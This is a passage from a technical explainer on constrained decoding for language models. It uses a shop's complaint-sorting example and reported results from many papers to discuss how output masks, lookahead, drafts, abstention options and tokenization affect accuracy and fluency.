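Weighted sampling corrects the shares while the answers are still incomplete. Dang and colleagues use a version called sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several partial answers, as beam search does, but chooses among them at random. It extends each partial answer with a token the mask allows, weights it by the feasible mass at that step, and then redraws the whole group in proportion to the weights.

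In the soccer example with two partial answers, "soccer" gets a weight of 0.1 at the next step and "used" gets 1. Each place in the new group then has a 91% chance of going to the "used" branch. Each branch's share approaches its target as the number of partial answers grows.

Dang and colleagues add lookahead, so that the first token's probability takes into account what can follow. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is simple enough for the software to calculate how likely it is to satisfy the constraint after each possible next token. The software uses this estimate to adjust the language model's probabilities. In the soccer example, an accurate estimate would cut the probability of starting with "soccer" from 60% to about 14%.

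They tested the method on 1,000 requests that required a function call and 500 questions that the model had to turn into SQL, a language for querying databases. The table gives the percentage of correct results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task and number of partial answers | Mask only | Mask with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls, 2 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Function calls, 16 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
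| SQL, 1 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| SQL, 4 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| SQL, 8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement on SQL came from keeping more partial answers, which took the plain mask from 59.8% to 67.2%. Lookahead added 1.9 points, or about ten questions out of 500, when eight partial answers were kept, but it did worse than the plain mask when only one was kept. It also made generation 3 to 10 times slower. Neither task used a whitelist, although the method accepts any constraint written as a finite automaton, including a prefix tree.

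*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a correction that needs less computation. Software that enforces a grammar already tracks where the text stands in that grammar, and the paper's system, SHIM, uses this information to estimate survival probabilities. SHIM takes 1,000 unconstrained samples from the language model and records the grammar position at every token, along with whether the finished text was valid. A small statistical model learns to predict validity from grammar position. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predicted survival probability.

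One example has 17 valid strings of five binary digits: 00000 and all 16 that start with 1. If the model picks each digit uniformly at random, 00000 should get a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the model still picks the first digit evenly and the mask then forces the remaining zeros. The ideal correction changes the first step's probabilities to 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

On 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average KL divergence from the target fell from 0.165 with plain masking to 0.038 with the simplest full version of SHIM. That version was closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking. On four SQL queries, the divergence fell on three and rose from 0.251 to 0.375 on the fourth.

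Özgü and colleagues measured how closely SHIM matched the model's own probabilities, but didn't check whether the outputs were correct. SHIM also relies on the grammar position being a good predictor of what the model will do next. For the shop, the chance that the model finishes with an allowed answer after "approve" probably depends on the customer's message, but SHIM would learn only an average over the messages in its training samples.

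*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) adds lookahead to beam search for required words, where the program knows which words must still appear. The standard method compares partial texts that have used the same number of required words, so it keeps those that used the common words first and left the rare ones to the end. Papay and Klinger subtract from each partial text's score an estimate of how hard the remaining words will be to include, based on how often the model uses each word. This led to more probable texts overall, but the estimate ignores context, so it can be badly off for a particular sentence. The bonus in *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* does a similar job for whitelists.

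### Long answers and off-list synonyms

Two other effects can favor the wrong allowed answer even when the mask causes no distortion. Both are already in the model's own probabilities, so the target includes them and the repairs above don't remove them.

Rescaling after masking favors long answers compared with raw scores, as happened with "approve with conditions". Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.4 on their first token, and every later token, including the end token, has a probability of 0.9. If the first answer needs one more token and the second needs seven, their joint probabilities are 0.36 and 0.19, so their target shares are 65% and 35%. Masked sampling gives each of them 50%, because the later tokens are the only ones allowed and masking raises their probabilities to 1.

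Which result is better depends on where the missing 10% goes at each step. If it goes to other wordings of the same long answer, the raw score is too low for that answer, and the 50% may better reflect the probability the model gives to its meaning. If it goes to different answers, the raw score should fall.

The other effect is competition from synonyms that aren't on the list. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem after surface forms, the different strings that can express one concept, such as "computer" and "PC". These strings split a fixed amount of probability, so a right answer can lose to a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. In the complaints example, the rival category (0.20) beats "damaged item" (0.18) if "broken item" (0.135) is missing from the list. Masking doesn't fix this, because rescaling spreads the blocked probability over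 the allowed answers without regard to meaning.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability in the same kind of task without the specific question. If "damaged item" has a probability of 0.05 without the customer's message and the rival has 0.10, the ratios are 3.6 and 2.0, and "damaged item" is chosen. SGLang's third scoring method and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's correction follow the same idea. But the division removes real information about how common each category is, so it can favor rare categories too much.

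A later reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that off-list strings can't change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, because even giving all of it to the runner-up wouldn't close the gap. With 0.60 and 0.30 on the top two answers and 0.05 off the list, the gap is 0.30, so the winner can't change. In the complaints example, the gap is 0.02 and at least 0.135 is off the list, so the missing synonym can decide the result. Naming the options in the prompt also moves probability onto the list, but accuracy doesn't always rise with it, since the extra probability can go to a wrong option as easily as to the right one.

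## Does the restriction make answers more or less accurate?

Under greedy decoding, a mask can't change a reply that was already on the list, because the model's most probable token is allowed at every step. This assumes that the prompt stays the same and that the mask allows the tokens the model normally uses for that reply. Any change in accuracy therefore comes from replies that would not have been on the list without the mask.

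The software can't use some of those replies. The mask can only help with these, since they already counted as wrong and the new reply may be right. Other replies are close enough for software to repair. If the shop's program would have read "damaged in transit" as "damaged item", the mask can do harm by steering the model to a different entry, as it did with the soccer gloves.

### Sorting text into categories

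Xu and Bouyarmane ran the experiment closest to the shop's task. Their four datasets contain general questions (TREC, 42 labels), requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE, 59), bank customers' requests (Banking77, 77) and requests from ten different domains (CLINC150, 150). Each model answered with and without a mask, both directly and after writing up to 300 tokens of reasoning. The masked and unmasked versions used the same prompt, which listed all the labels. Software loosely matched each unmasked reply to the labels before scoring it. They ran every test five times with greedy decoding.

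The table gives accuracy in per cent for direct answers, first without the mask and then with it.

| Model | TREC | MASSIVE | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3 → 23.7 | 53.4 → 53.8 | 4.8 → 24.8 | 8.8 → 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 37.6 | 65.7 → 69.5 | 48.4 → 53.4 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.3 → 41.6 | 74.6 → 74.6 | 48.8 → 56.8 | 72.4 → 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.6 → 63.7 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 71.6 → 71.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
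| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 → 72.9 | 76.8 → 79.3 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

The mask raised accuracy in 14 of these 20 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. Three of the gains are under half a point and mean little, because the standard deviation across runs was between 1 and 7 points.

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained most because it most often gave answers outside the list. Without a mask, 6.6% of its replies to the bank requests were valid and 4.8% were right. A bank's software would have rejected the 93.4% that were invalid and stored a wrong label in 1.8% of cases. With the mask, it would have stored a label every time, but 75.2% of the labels would have been wrong. The bank would get five times as many right answers but about forty times as many wrong ones that look right, so it is worse off if a person would have dealt with the rejected messages.

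Three of the four losses are on CLINC150, including Gemma's. Without a mask, 99.6% of Gemma's replies there were valid, yet the mask lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points. Under greedy decoding, a mask doesn't change a reply that is already exactly valid, so it should have been able to change only 0.4% of them. The most likely explanation is that the validity figure counts replies after the loose matching, which would accept "play music" for "play_music". The mask would then have changed some near-misses that the matching had counted as correct. For a capable model and a list of ordinary phrases, a good matching program may therefore give more accurate answers than a mask.

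Xu and Bouyarmane report that constrained decoding gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 settings. That count compares the better of the two masked results (direct and after reasoning) with the better of the two unmasked ones. Qwen3-8B on CLINC150 is one of the 21, although the mask lowered its direct accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%, because reasoning followed by a mask reached 73.8%. That is 1.4 points above the best unmasked result, with standard deviations of about 3 points. The count supports only the conclusion that a developer who tries both masked methods can usually match or beat unmasked output.

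Reasoning before answering improved accuracy for only some models. With the mask on, it helped both Qwen models on all four datasets, raising Qwen3-8B from 41.6% to 63.1% on TREC. It lowered accuracy for Mistral and gpt-oss on every dataset, and for Gemma on three of the four. The 300-token limit may have cut some of the reasoning short.

The prompt and the mask should also use the same labels. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When they kept the prompt but changed the mask to allow only substitutes, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The best model dropped from 94.6% to 85.8%. A shop that puts plain descriptions in the prompt and database codes in the mask risks a similar loss.

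### Questions that need working

Sorting a complaint takes little reasoning, but working out a refund can require reasoning about several dates and prices. In 2024, Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats did more harm. dottxt, the company behind the Outlines library, replied the same year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs also differed in other ways. Researchers have since tried to separate the harm caused by asking for a format from the harm caused by masking disallowed tokens.

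The largest of these tests, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), gave six open-weight models competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without a mask. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 76 of the 144 combinations of model, task, format and mask setting, and it fell in 72 of those. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a format and no mask, and 55.7% with both.

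Two other experiments suggest the opposite. Reddy and colleagues ran six models on 500 competition mathematics problems with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that described the JSON format, then with both that prompt and a mask. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Experiment | Asking for the format | Adding the mask |
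|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues, range | −0.2 to −5.2 | −9.4 to −27.6 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*: Qwen3-8B | between −5.7 and +3.4 for all three models | −1.2 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*: gpt-oss-20b | as above | −4.4 (noisy) |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*: Llama 3.1 8B | as above | −25.3 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the mask lets the model reason before it answers. Lee and colleagues' formats have a reasoning field before the answer field, while the example format in Reddy and colleagues' paper has only an answer field. A model given that format only in its prompt can still write out its reasoning before the JSON, but a mask forces it to answer immediately. Accuracy then falls mainly because the model can't reason first, and less because of the reweighting of probabilities described in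 the last section.

In *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026) made OLMo 2, an open model, skip its reasoning and begin with "The answer is:". For the 13-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, accuracy on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) fell from 84.9% to 16.1%. Accuracy changed much less on two sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, falling from 83.7% to 79.5% on one and rising from 77.2% to 78.0% on the other. The forced opening was similar in all three tests, so it can't by itself explain the drop in mathematics.

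There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning beforehand, can solve only a restricted class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems, however long the input. The result applies to a whitelist with no room for reasoning, because the model must commit to an answer after only a few steps of computation.

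Adding a reasoning field to the JSON doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on joining the last letters of four names, with a mask in every case. Llama 3 8B got 2.0% right when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text before a masked answer. For Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 93.3% and 95.7%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models lose the most accuracy because they need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format makes them fit those steps into quoted strings and field names. The paper uses the phrase "wrong answer, valid schema" for output that is incorrect but follows the required format.

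In the same experiments, masks also raised accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced only the JSON format, Llama 3 8B's score stayed at 53.6%. When the mask also required an answer of exactly four letters, in effect a very long whitelist, the score rose to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", while the masked answer was "aady". Some of their other gains depend on strict scoring. An unmasked reply counted as wrong if it wrapped correct JSON in a markdown code fence, which one line of ordinary code could have removed. That rule helps explain why Gemma 2 went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when the mask was on.

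These losses don't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer. The proof applies to sampling and assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer are the same with or without the mask. A mask that removes the reasoning violates the last assumption.

Commercial models seem to lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested four of them using each vendor's JSON mode, and the table shows the change from free text in percentage points.

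| Model | Science | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −1.5 | +0.7 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.0 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.5 | +4.7 | +7.6 |

None of the four was its maker's strongest model, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the largest ones. The companies may have trained the models on JSON, and the benefit may not extend to other formats. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell 59.4 points under a mask for XML. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. A developer using a model like this should put the whitelist in a JSON enum and test any other kind of grammar carefully.

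Other results are just as mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which strict enforcement produced 100% valid output but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Experimental errors can also make masking appear to reduce accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes an early Qwen score of 0.272 that was impossibly low because the test had cut off the model's reasoning.

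### Writing a draft first

If missing work causes most of the loss, the model should do the work before the mask applies. Reddy and colleagues call their version Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. It has two steps:

1. The model answers freely, with no mask. This draft may contain reasoning, a plan or a full answer in any wording.
2. The software adds the draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final answer under the mask.

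They attribute this to the draft raising the feasible mass, the probability on allowed tokens. In the complaints example, the feasible mass at the first token was 0.50, including 0.40 on "damaged". If the prompt also contained the draft "The teapot's lid broke on the way, so this is a damaged item," the model might give "damaged" a probability of 0.95, and the mask would remove at most 0.05.

They tested the method on four sets of mathematics and logic problems, using six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and counted an answer as correct only if it was also valid. Average accuracy was 32.9% with masking alone and 43.5% when the model wrote a draft first. The table shows the results for two of the four sets. Its last column gives the accuracy of free answers, with no format to follow.

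| Model size | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft then mask | Competition maths, mask only | Competition maths, draft then mask | Competition maths, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

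The draft helped every model, but on competition mathematics it recovered only a third to three quarters of the accuracy lost to the mask. The improvement also doesn't show that feasible mass is the cause, because a draft contains the working as well as the wording, and the working is enough to explain most of a gain in mathematics.

Lee and colleagues had similar results when the model answered freely and a second pass reformatted the answer. Compared with answering directly in the required format, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and lowered it in 2. Letting the model think privately before giving a single formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. The second pass is safer, although it takes two calls to the model.

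The masked step is easier than drafting, so a smaller model can do it. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model writing drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model giving the masked answers together reached about 91% accuracy, compared with 86% for a 14-billion-parameter model under a mask alone. Taking a majority vote among 13 drafts before the masked step also raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 83%.

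Messages on the shop's complaints form need little reasoning, so a draft is probably worth the extra call only if tests show that direct answers are often wrong. A draft matters more for refund decisions that depend on a purchase date, a price and a policy. The mask doesn't check the draft's reasoning, so if the draft has the wrong number of days since purchase, the final answer will usually repeat the mistake in a valid form.

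### Getting an answer before the tokens run out

A model that reasons freely may use up its token limit before it answers, or answer in a form that software misreads. In an example from Hammal and colleagues, a model whose answer is 576 ends with "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes," and a program that takes the last number extracts 96. In another case, the model ends with "B. A paramecium does not photosynthesize its own food", and a program looking for the last single capital letter picks A.

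The simplest fix is to let the model finish, remove its end token, and use a mask to force it to continue with "The answer is:" and one of the allowed answers. With the larger instruction-trained OLMo 2 model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.9% to 87.7% and changed multiple-choice scores by less than one point. The fix fails when the model never finishes. The 13-billion-parameter version without instruction training finished within the limit on 84% of GSM8K problems but only 30% of the competition mathematics problems.

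Hammal and colleagues' other method prepares an answer while the model is still reasoning. The software keeps two texts, one that reasons freely and one that has switched to the answer:

1. At each step, it takes the probability of the most likely next token and subtracts the probability of the most likely token that could begin the answer. The difference is the penalty for switching now.
2. If this penalty is lower than the penalty at the point where the current answer branched off, the software drops that answer and starts a new one from here.
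3. Otherwise it extends the current answer by one allowed token. When the answer is complete, the software saves it and starts another.
4. When the reasoning ends or reaches the limit, the software completes any unfinished answer and returns the last one.

Suppose that halfway through a calculation the model gives "Since" a probability of 0.60 and "The" 0.05. Switching to "The answer is:" then has a penalty of 0.55, the difference between the two. After the calculation, the model might give "Therefore" 0.40 and "The" 0.35, so the penalty is 0.05 and the software starts a new answer there.

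Every output then ended with an answer in the right format. For the version without instruction training, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. Returning the last answer is essential. The instruction-trained model scored 87.1% on GSM8K with the last answer but 24.1% with the lowest-penalty answer, because the lowest penalty often came early, when the model had only an intermediate result.

A forced answer can still be a guess. In one example, the reasoning stops at "Since John has 54 candies and", and the software adds "The answer is: 21." That answer is correct, but a wrong guess would have looked the same. Anyone using this method should record which replies reached the length limit and have someone check a sample of them.

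### When the right answer isn't on the list

When the right answer is missing from the list, the model has to give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, unless the list has an abstention option and the model uses it. The classification datasets above don't measure this risk, because they test questions whose right label is on the list.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tests six models that process images and text on multiple-choice questions about videos, with the right option removed. The models were almost as confident in the wrong option they chose as they had been when the right one was available. When the list included "None of the above", they gave it a probability close to zero. Text classifiers may behave differently, but a shop shouldn't assume that adding the option will catch misplaced messages.

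The model may ignore the option when it applies or choose it when a better answer exists. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tests for both errors by making the option the right answer to some questions and a wrong alternative in others. The shop can do the same with its own messages. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 test messages fit one of the four entries, that the model gets 810 of those right, and that the other 100 fit none. Without the option, the database receives 810 right entries and 190 wrong ones. With the option, suppose the model abstains on 60 of the 100 misfits and on 20 messages that do fit, 15 of which it would have got right.

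| | No abstention option | With "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| Right entries stored | 810 | 795 |
| Wrong entries stored | 190 | 125 |
| Messages left for a person | 0 | 80 |

The option removes 65 wrong entries, but it also removes 15 right ones and leaves staff 80 messages to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong entry does. A test set with no messages that fit none of the allowed answers would show only the loss of the 15 right entries.

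The wording of the prompt probably matters too. An instruction to "select exactly one" discourages the model from abstaining. It would be better to describe "none of these" like any other category, with examples such as questions about opening hours. Competition between synonyms also makes the model less likely to choose this option, because its natural reply might be "not a complaint" or "general enquiry", and neither is on the list.

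### Why the masked probability is a poor sign of confidence

The probability after masking measures only how an answer compares with the other allowed answers, so developers can't rely on a low probability to spot forced answers. In the following example, also with invented numbers, one customer asks about opening hours and another asks for their money back.

| Answer | Opening hours: model's own probability | Opening hours: share of the list | Money back: model's own probability | Money back: share of the list |
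|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.020 | 67% | 0.60 | 67% |
| late delivery | 0.006 | 20% | 0.18 | 20% |
| wrong item | 0.003 | 10% | 0.09 | 10% |
| damaged item | 0.001 | 3% | 0.03 | 3% |
| All four, P(W) | 0.030 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

Both messages get "refund" with a share of 67%, and only P(W) distinguishes them. Without the restriction, the model would have answered outside the whitelist 97% of the time for the first message and 10% of the time for the second.

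Masked probabilities can be even more misleading within an answer. Rescaling raises a token's probability to 1 when it is the only one allowed, so a program that averages these values over a long label can report high confidence in an answer that the model would almost never have written. In Reddy and colleagues' equation example, the masked model gave the wrong answer, 27, a probability of 0.46. With a draft in the prompt, the right answer, 14, had a probability close to 1. But high confidence after a draft mostly shows that the model is repeating the draft, and a wrong draft could produce the same confidence.

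The software can calculate P(W) exactly for a short list by adding the joint probabilities of all the answers, and it can find limits for a long one. P(W) can't be higher than the feasible mass at the first token, because every allowed answer starts with an allowed token. It can't be lower than the sum of the raw probabilities of the finished answers that beam search has found. For the refund list, a beam of width 2 that runs to the end finds "reject" (0.225) and "approve with conditions" (0.108), so P(W) must lie between 0.333 and 0.60. The true value is 0.429. Both methods require the model's raw probabilities, so they don't work with a commercial interface that returns only the rescaled ones.

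A low P(W) is a reason to look at a message, but the answer may still be right, because the model may favor different words for the same category, such as "broken item". A high P(W) is even weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a prompt that lists four entries and demands one of them pushes P(W) toward 1 for almost any message. P(W) is more useful when the prompt describes the categories and lets the model answer that none applies.

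The shop can avoid this problem by asking the model whether the message is a complaint about an order before showing it the four entries, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the whitelist. The model can then answer "no" directly, without having to reject every option on a list. The shop can also run the model once without a mask and compare the free reply with the masked entry. If the free reply is "We open at nine" and the masked entry is "refund", a person should read the message.

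Any of these signals needs a cut-off, which the shop can choose using past messages that staff have sorted, including some that fit no category. For instance, it can rank these messages by P(W) and see how many wrong entries it would catch by sending the lowest 5% to a person. The cut-off depends on the model, the prompt and the list, so the shop has to reset it when any of them changes.

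## What happens to fluency when the allowed text is longer than a label?

A label such as "damaged item" doesn't have to read well, because it goes into a database field, but a reply to a customer does. If the whitelist consists of whole sentences, each output is as fluent as its author made it. Templates can produce grammatical errors where the fixed words meet a filled slot. Text copied from a corpus (a large collection of documents) can stop mid-thought or fit badly with what comes before it.

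### Libraries of whole sentences

Suppose a customer attaches a photo of the broken teapot, and the model picks the approved reply "We're sorry your item arrived damaged. Please send us a photo." The reply is fluent, but the customer has already sent a photo. Proofreading the library won't catch this kind of mistake, so the shop has to test the replies on real messages.

Approved sentences can also clash with each other. A library of 200 gives 39,800 ways to send two different sentences in a row, too many for anyone to check by hand. For example, "It will appear on your bank statement within five days" works well after a sentence about a refund but makes no sense after "We have sent a replacement". Writers can avoid many of these clashes by not starting sentences with words such as "it" or "however".

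The wording can affect which reply the model picks. Suppose two replies have 12 tokens each, and one is closer to the model's usual phrasing, so its tokens have an average probability of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the other. Over 12 tokens, that makes it about 32 times as probable, so the model may pick it even when the other reply fits the message better. The shop can prevent this by giving each reply a short label, such as "ask for photo". The prompt lists the labels with their sentences, the model picks a label, and a lookup table supplies the sentence.

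### Templates and grammatical agreement

The template "We will send you a [item]" works for a teapot, but it also produces "a umbrella" and "a scissors". A conditional tree fixes this by making the item depend on the article:

```
We will send you
├── a
│   ├── teapot
│   ├── lamp
│   └── pair of scissors
└── an
    └── umbrella
```

Every output is now grammatical, but the model has to choose the article before the item, so greedy decoding can miss "umbrella" just as it missed "reject" on the refund list. If the order record already names the item, ordinary software can fill in both words.

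Numbers cause similar errors, such as "Your 1 items have shipped". English needs one branch for 1 and another for everything else. In Polish, one parcel is "1 paczka", two are "2 paczki" and five are "5 paczek", but 22 takes "paczki" and 12 takes "paczek". An automaton can handle this by tracking the last two digits.

In German, a kettle is "den Wasserkocher" after "für" and "dem Wasserkocher" after "mit", so the list needs a form of each noun for every case the templates use. In French, "Le vase est arrivé cassé" becomes "La théière est arrivée cassée" for a teapot. The noun's gender changes two later words, so the tree needs a separate copy of the rest of the sentence for each gender, or four copies to cover both singular and plural.

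A tree can't supply facts that the shop doesn't have, such as a customer's gender. The choice between "satisfait" and "satisfaite" in a French reply depends on it, so whoever writes the replies should choose a sentence that avoids the word.

### How the fixed words break into tokens

The fixed words of a template allow only one path, so software can insert them without having the model generate them. The software may then split the words into different tokens from those the model would have generated. A tokenizer always splits a given string in the same way, called the string's canonical tokenization, and the model's training text contains only these splits. They aren't always obvious. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Thing", which the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits into "T" and "hing".

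Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, showed that a fixed template can make a model's output much less probable. They asked Mistral 7B for one sentence about a person, in JSON, and measured the output's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability per token. Perplexity was 4.17 when the model wrote freely and between 24.5 and 26.75 when a template supplied the JSON. The average probability per token therefore fell from about 0.24 to 0.04, though this was a single prompt.

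They also measured accuracy on 400 school mathematics problems and 400 sentences in which the model had to find names. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

| Method | Mathematics, % right | Finding names, % right | Perplexity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5 | 21.0 | 1.64 |
| Fixed template | 34.5 | 9.8 | 1.62 |
| Template with flexible spacing | 40.3 | 19.0 | 1.74 |
| llama.cpp grammar | 37.5 | 11.7 | 1.75 |
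| DOMINO, their method | 41.8 | 21.0 | 1.74 |

The fixed template had the lowest perplexity on the mathematics problems but was the least accurate method on both tasks, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether the answers are right.

DOMINO does better because it allows bridge tokens, which span a boundary in the grammar, such as a single token containing a space and a quotation mark. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues blocked all bridge tokens, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 30.8%. When they allowed only the shorter ones, it fell to 10.0%, because the model had to use irregular spacing. The models they tested were small ones from 2023, and newer models may cope better.

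A character tree that contains the whole template allows bridge tokens, because it accepts any token whose characters stay on a path. But if software inserts the fixed words separately, and they end with "will arrive on" and a space, the model can't use its usual token for "Monday", which includes the space. *Guidance*, a library for writing such templates, uses token healing, which removes the last token of the fixed text and makes the model write that part again. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that token healing raised accuracy by more than 5 points in some tests and lowered it by 6.3 in another. A simpler fix is to end the fixed text at "on" and start every slot entry with the space.

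More recent evidence suggests that how the fixed text is split into tokens can change what the model puts in the slots. Zhang and Arora (2026), in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, generated JSON profiles of fictional characters in two ways. In one, the model chose its own tokens for the fixed text under a mask. In the other, software inserted the fixed text using its standard tokens. Every output was valid, but the two versions agreed on only 85–96% of the enum values, 47–69% of the numbers and 50–74% of the free-text values.

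The difference can start when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one case, a small Qwen model assigned a single space about 1.3 times the probability of the standard three-space token. After choosing the single space, it kept using short tokens and split the field name "house" into "h", "ous" and "e". On a second system, where rounding reversed the choice, both methods gave identical text for all 128 requests with the same model.

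Neither version was consistently more probable under the model, and Zhang and Arora didn't measure which had more correct values. But when a field has only one right value, two different entries can't both be right, so a developer who changes how the software writes brackets and field names should retest accuracy, even if the whitelist stays the same.

Forcing the standard split everywhere seems to make little difference to quality. Vieira and colleagues proved that blocking all other splits can only bring a model closer to the token sequences it was trained to predict. In practice the gain was small. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the information needed to encode a text from Wikipedia fell by about 1%. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) tested the same restriction on translation, spell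 checking, rephrasing and mathematics, with two open models writing German. Scores fell in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed the same in the other two. The researchers attribute the small losses to the mask sometimes leaving only improbable continuations.

Unusual splits also tend to persist. When a commercial model translating into German split a word unusually, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. Models cope well with unusual splits in text they read, according to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), but that doesn't show how well they write when a mask forces such splits on them. For a library or a template, the standard split is a sensible default. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) describes how to enforce it for patterns as well as lists.

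Choosing better tokens doesn't help when the model would have used different words. The feasible mass is then low at many steps, and the model predicts each new word from text that includes the forced ones. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where a mask that enforced TypeScript's rules gave worse results than no mask. The paper attributes this partly to a mismatch between the programs the mask allows and the correct programs the model would write.

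### Copied text that stops or joins badly

A copied span can read well and still lose its meaning when it is cut out of its sentence, as "a late delivery" did.

Joining spans can also produce misleading text. If one page says "Returns are free" and another offers a guarantee "within 90 days", the model can copy both and produce "Returns are free within 90 days", a fluent sentence that no document contains. Copying only whole sentences avoids both problems.

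Propositions, which make sense without the text around them, were also easier for the model to find. When Jain and colleagues compared indexes across a set of questions, the top result was right for 20.6% of questions with sentences, 19.0% with paragraphs and 33.9% with propositions. Propositions averaged 11 words and sentences 21, so their shorter length may also have helped.

### Alternating copied and free text

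Jain and colleagues' system, RICHES, mixes copied statements with text of the model's own. Asked what distinction a certain former basketball player holds, it works like this:

1. The model freely writes a few keywords about the player's team.
2. It writes a marker that switches the mask on, and copies a statement that Muggsy Bogues played for that team.
3. A closing marker switches the mask off, and the model writes new keywords about Bogues.
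4. It copies a statement that he is the shortest player in the history of the league.
5. It writes the answer freely.

The copied statements are complete sentences, but each repeats the player's full name, so together they read like a list of notes. The repetition is acceptable in evidence beneath an answer but would be tiresome in a letter.

RICHES uses its full beam only for copying and writes the rest, including keywords, greedily. Otherwise, ten slightly different sets of keywords could fill all ten places in the beam and leave no room for different statements.

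On a standard set of questions, the F1 score for answers was 19.3 with a beam of 1 and 40.2 with a beam of 10. Using the full beam for the free text as well lowered the score to 36.9, below the 37.9 the system reached without keywords.

The table compares F1 scores for answers to questions that need one fact and to two sets of questions that need several. All the systems use PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

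| System | One fact | Several facts (HotpotQA) | Several facts (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.4 | 39.1 | 18.3 |
| Repeated searches with a separate search engine | 34.4 | 34.2 | 17.5 |
| RICHES, same model | 40.2 | 41.0 | 19.1 |
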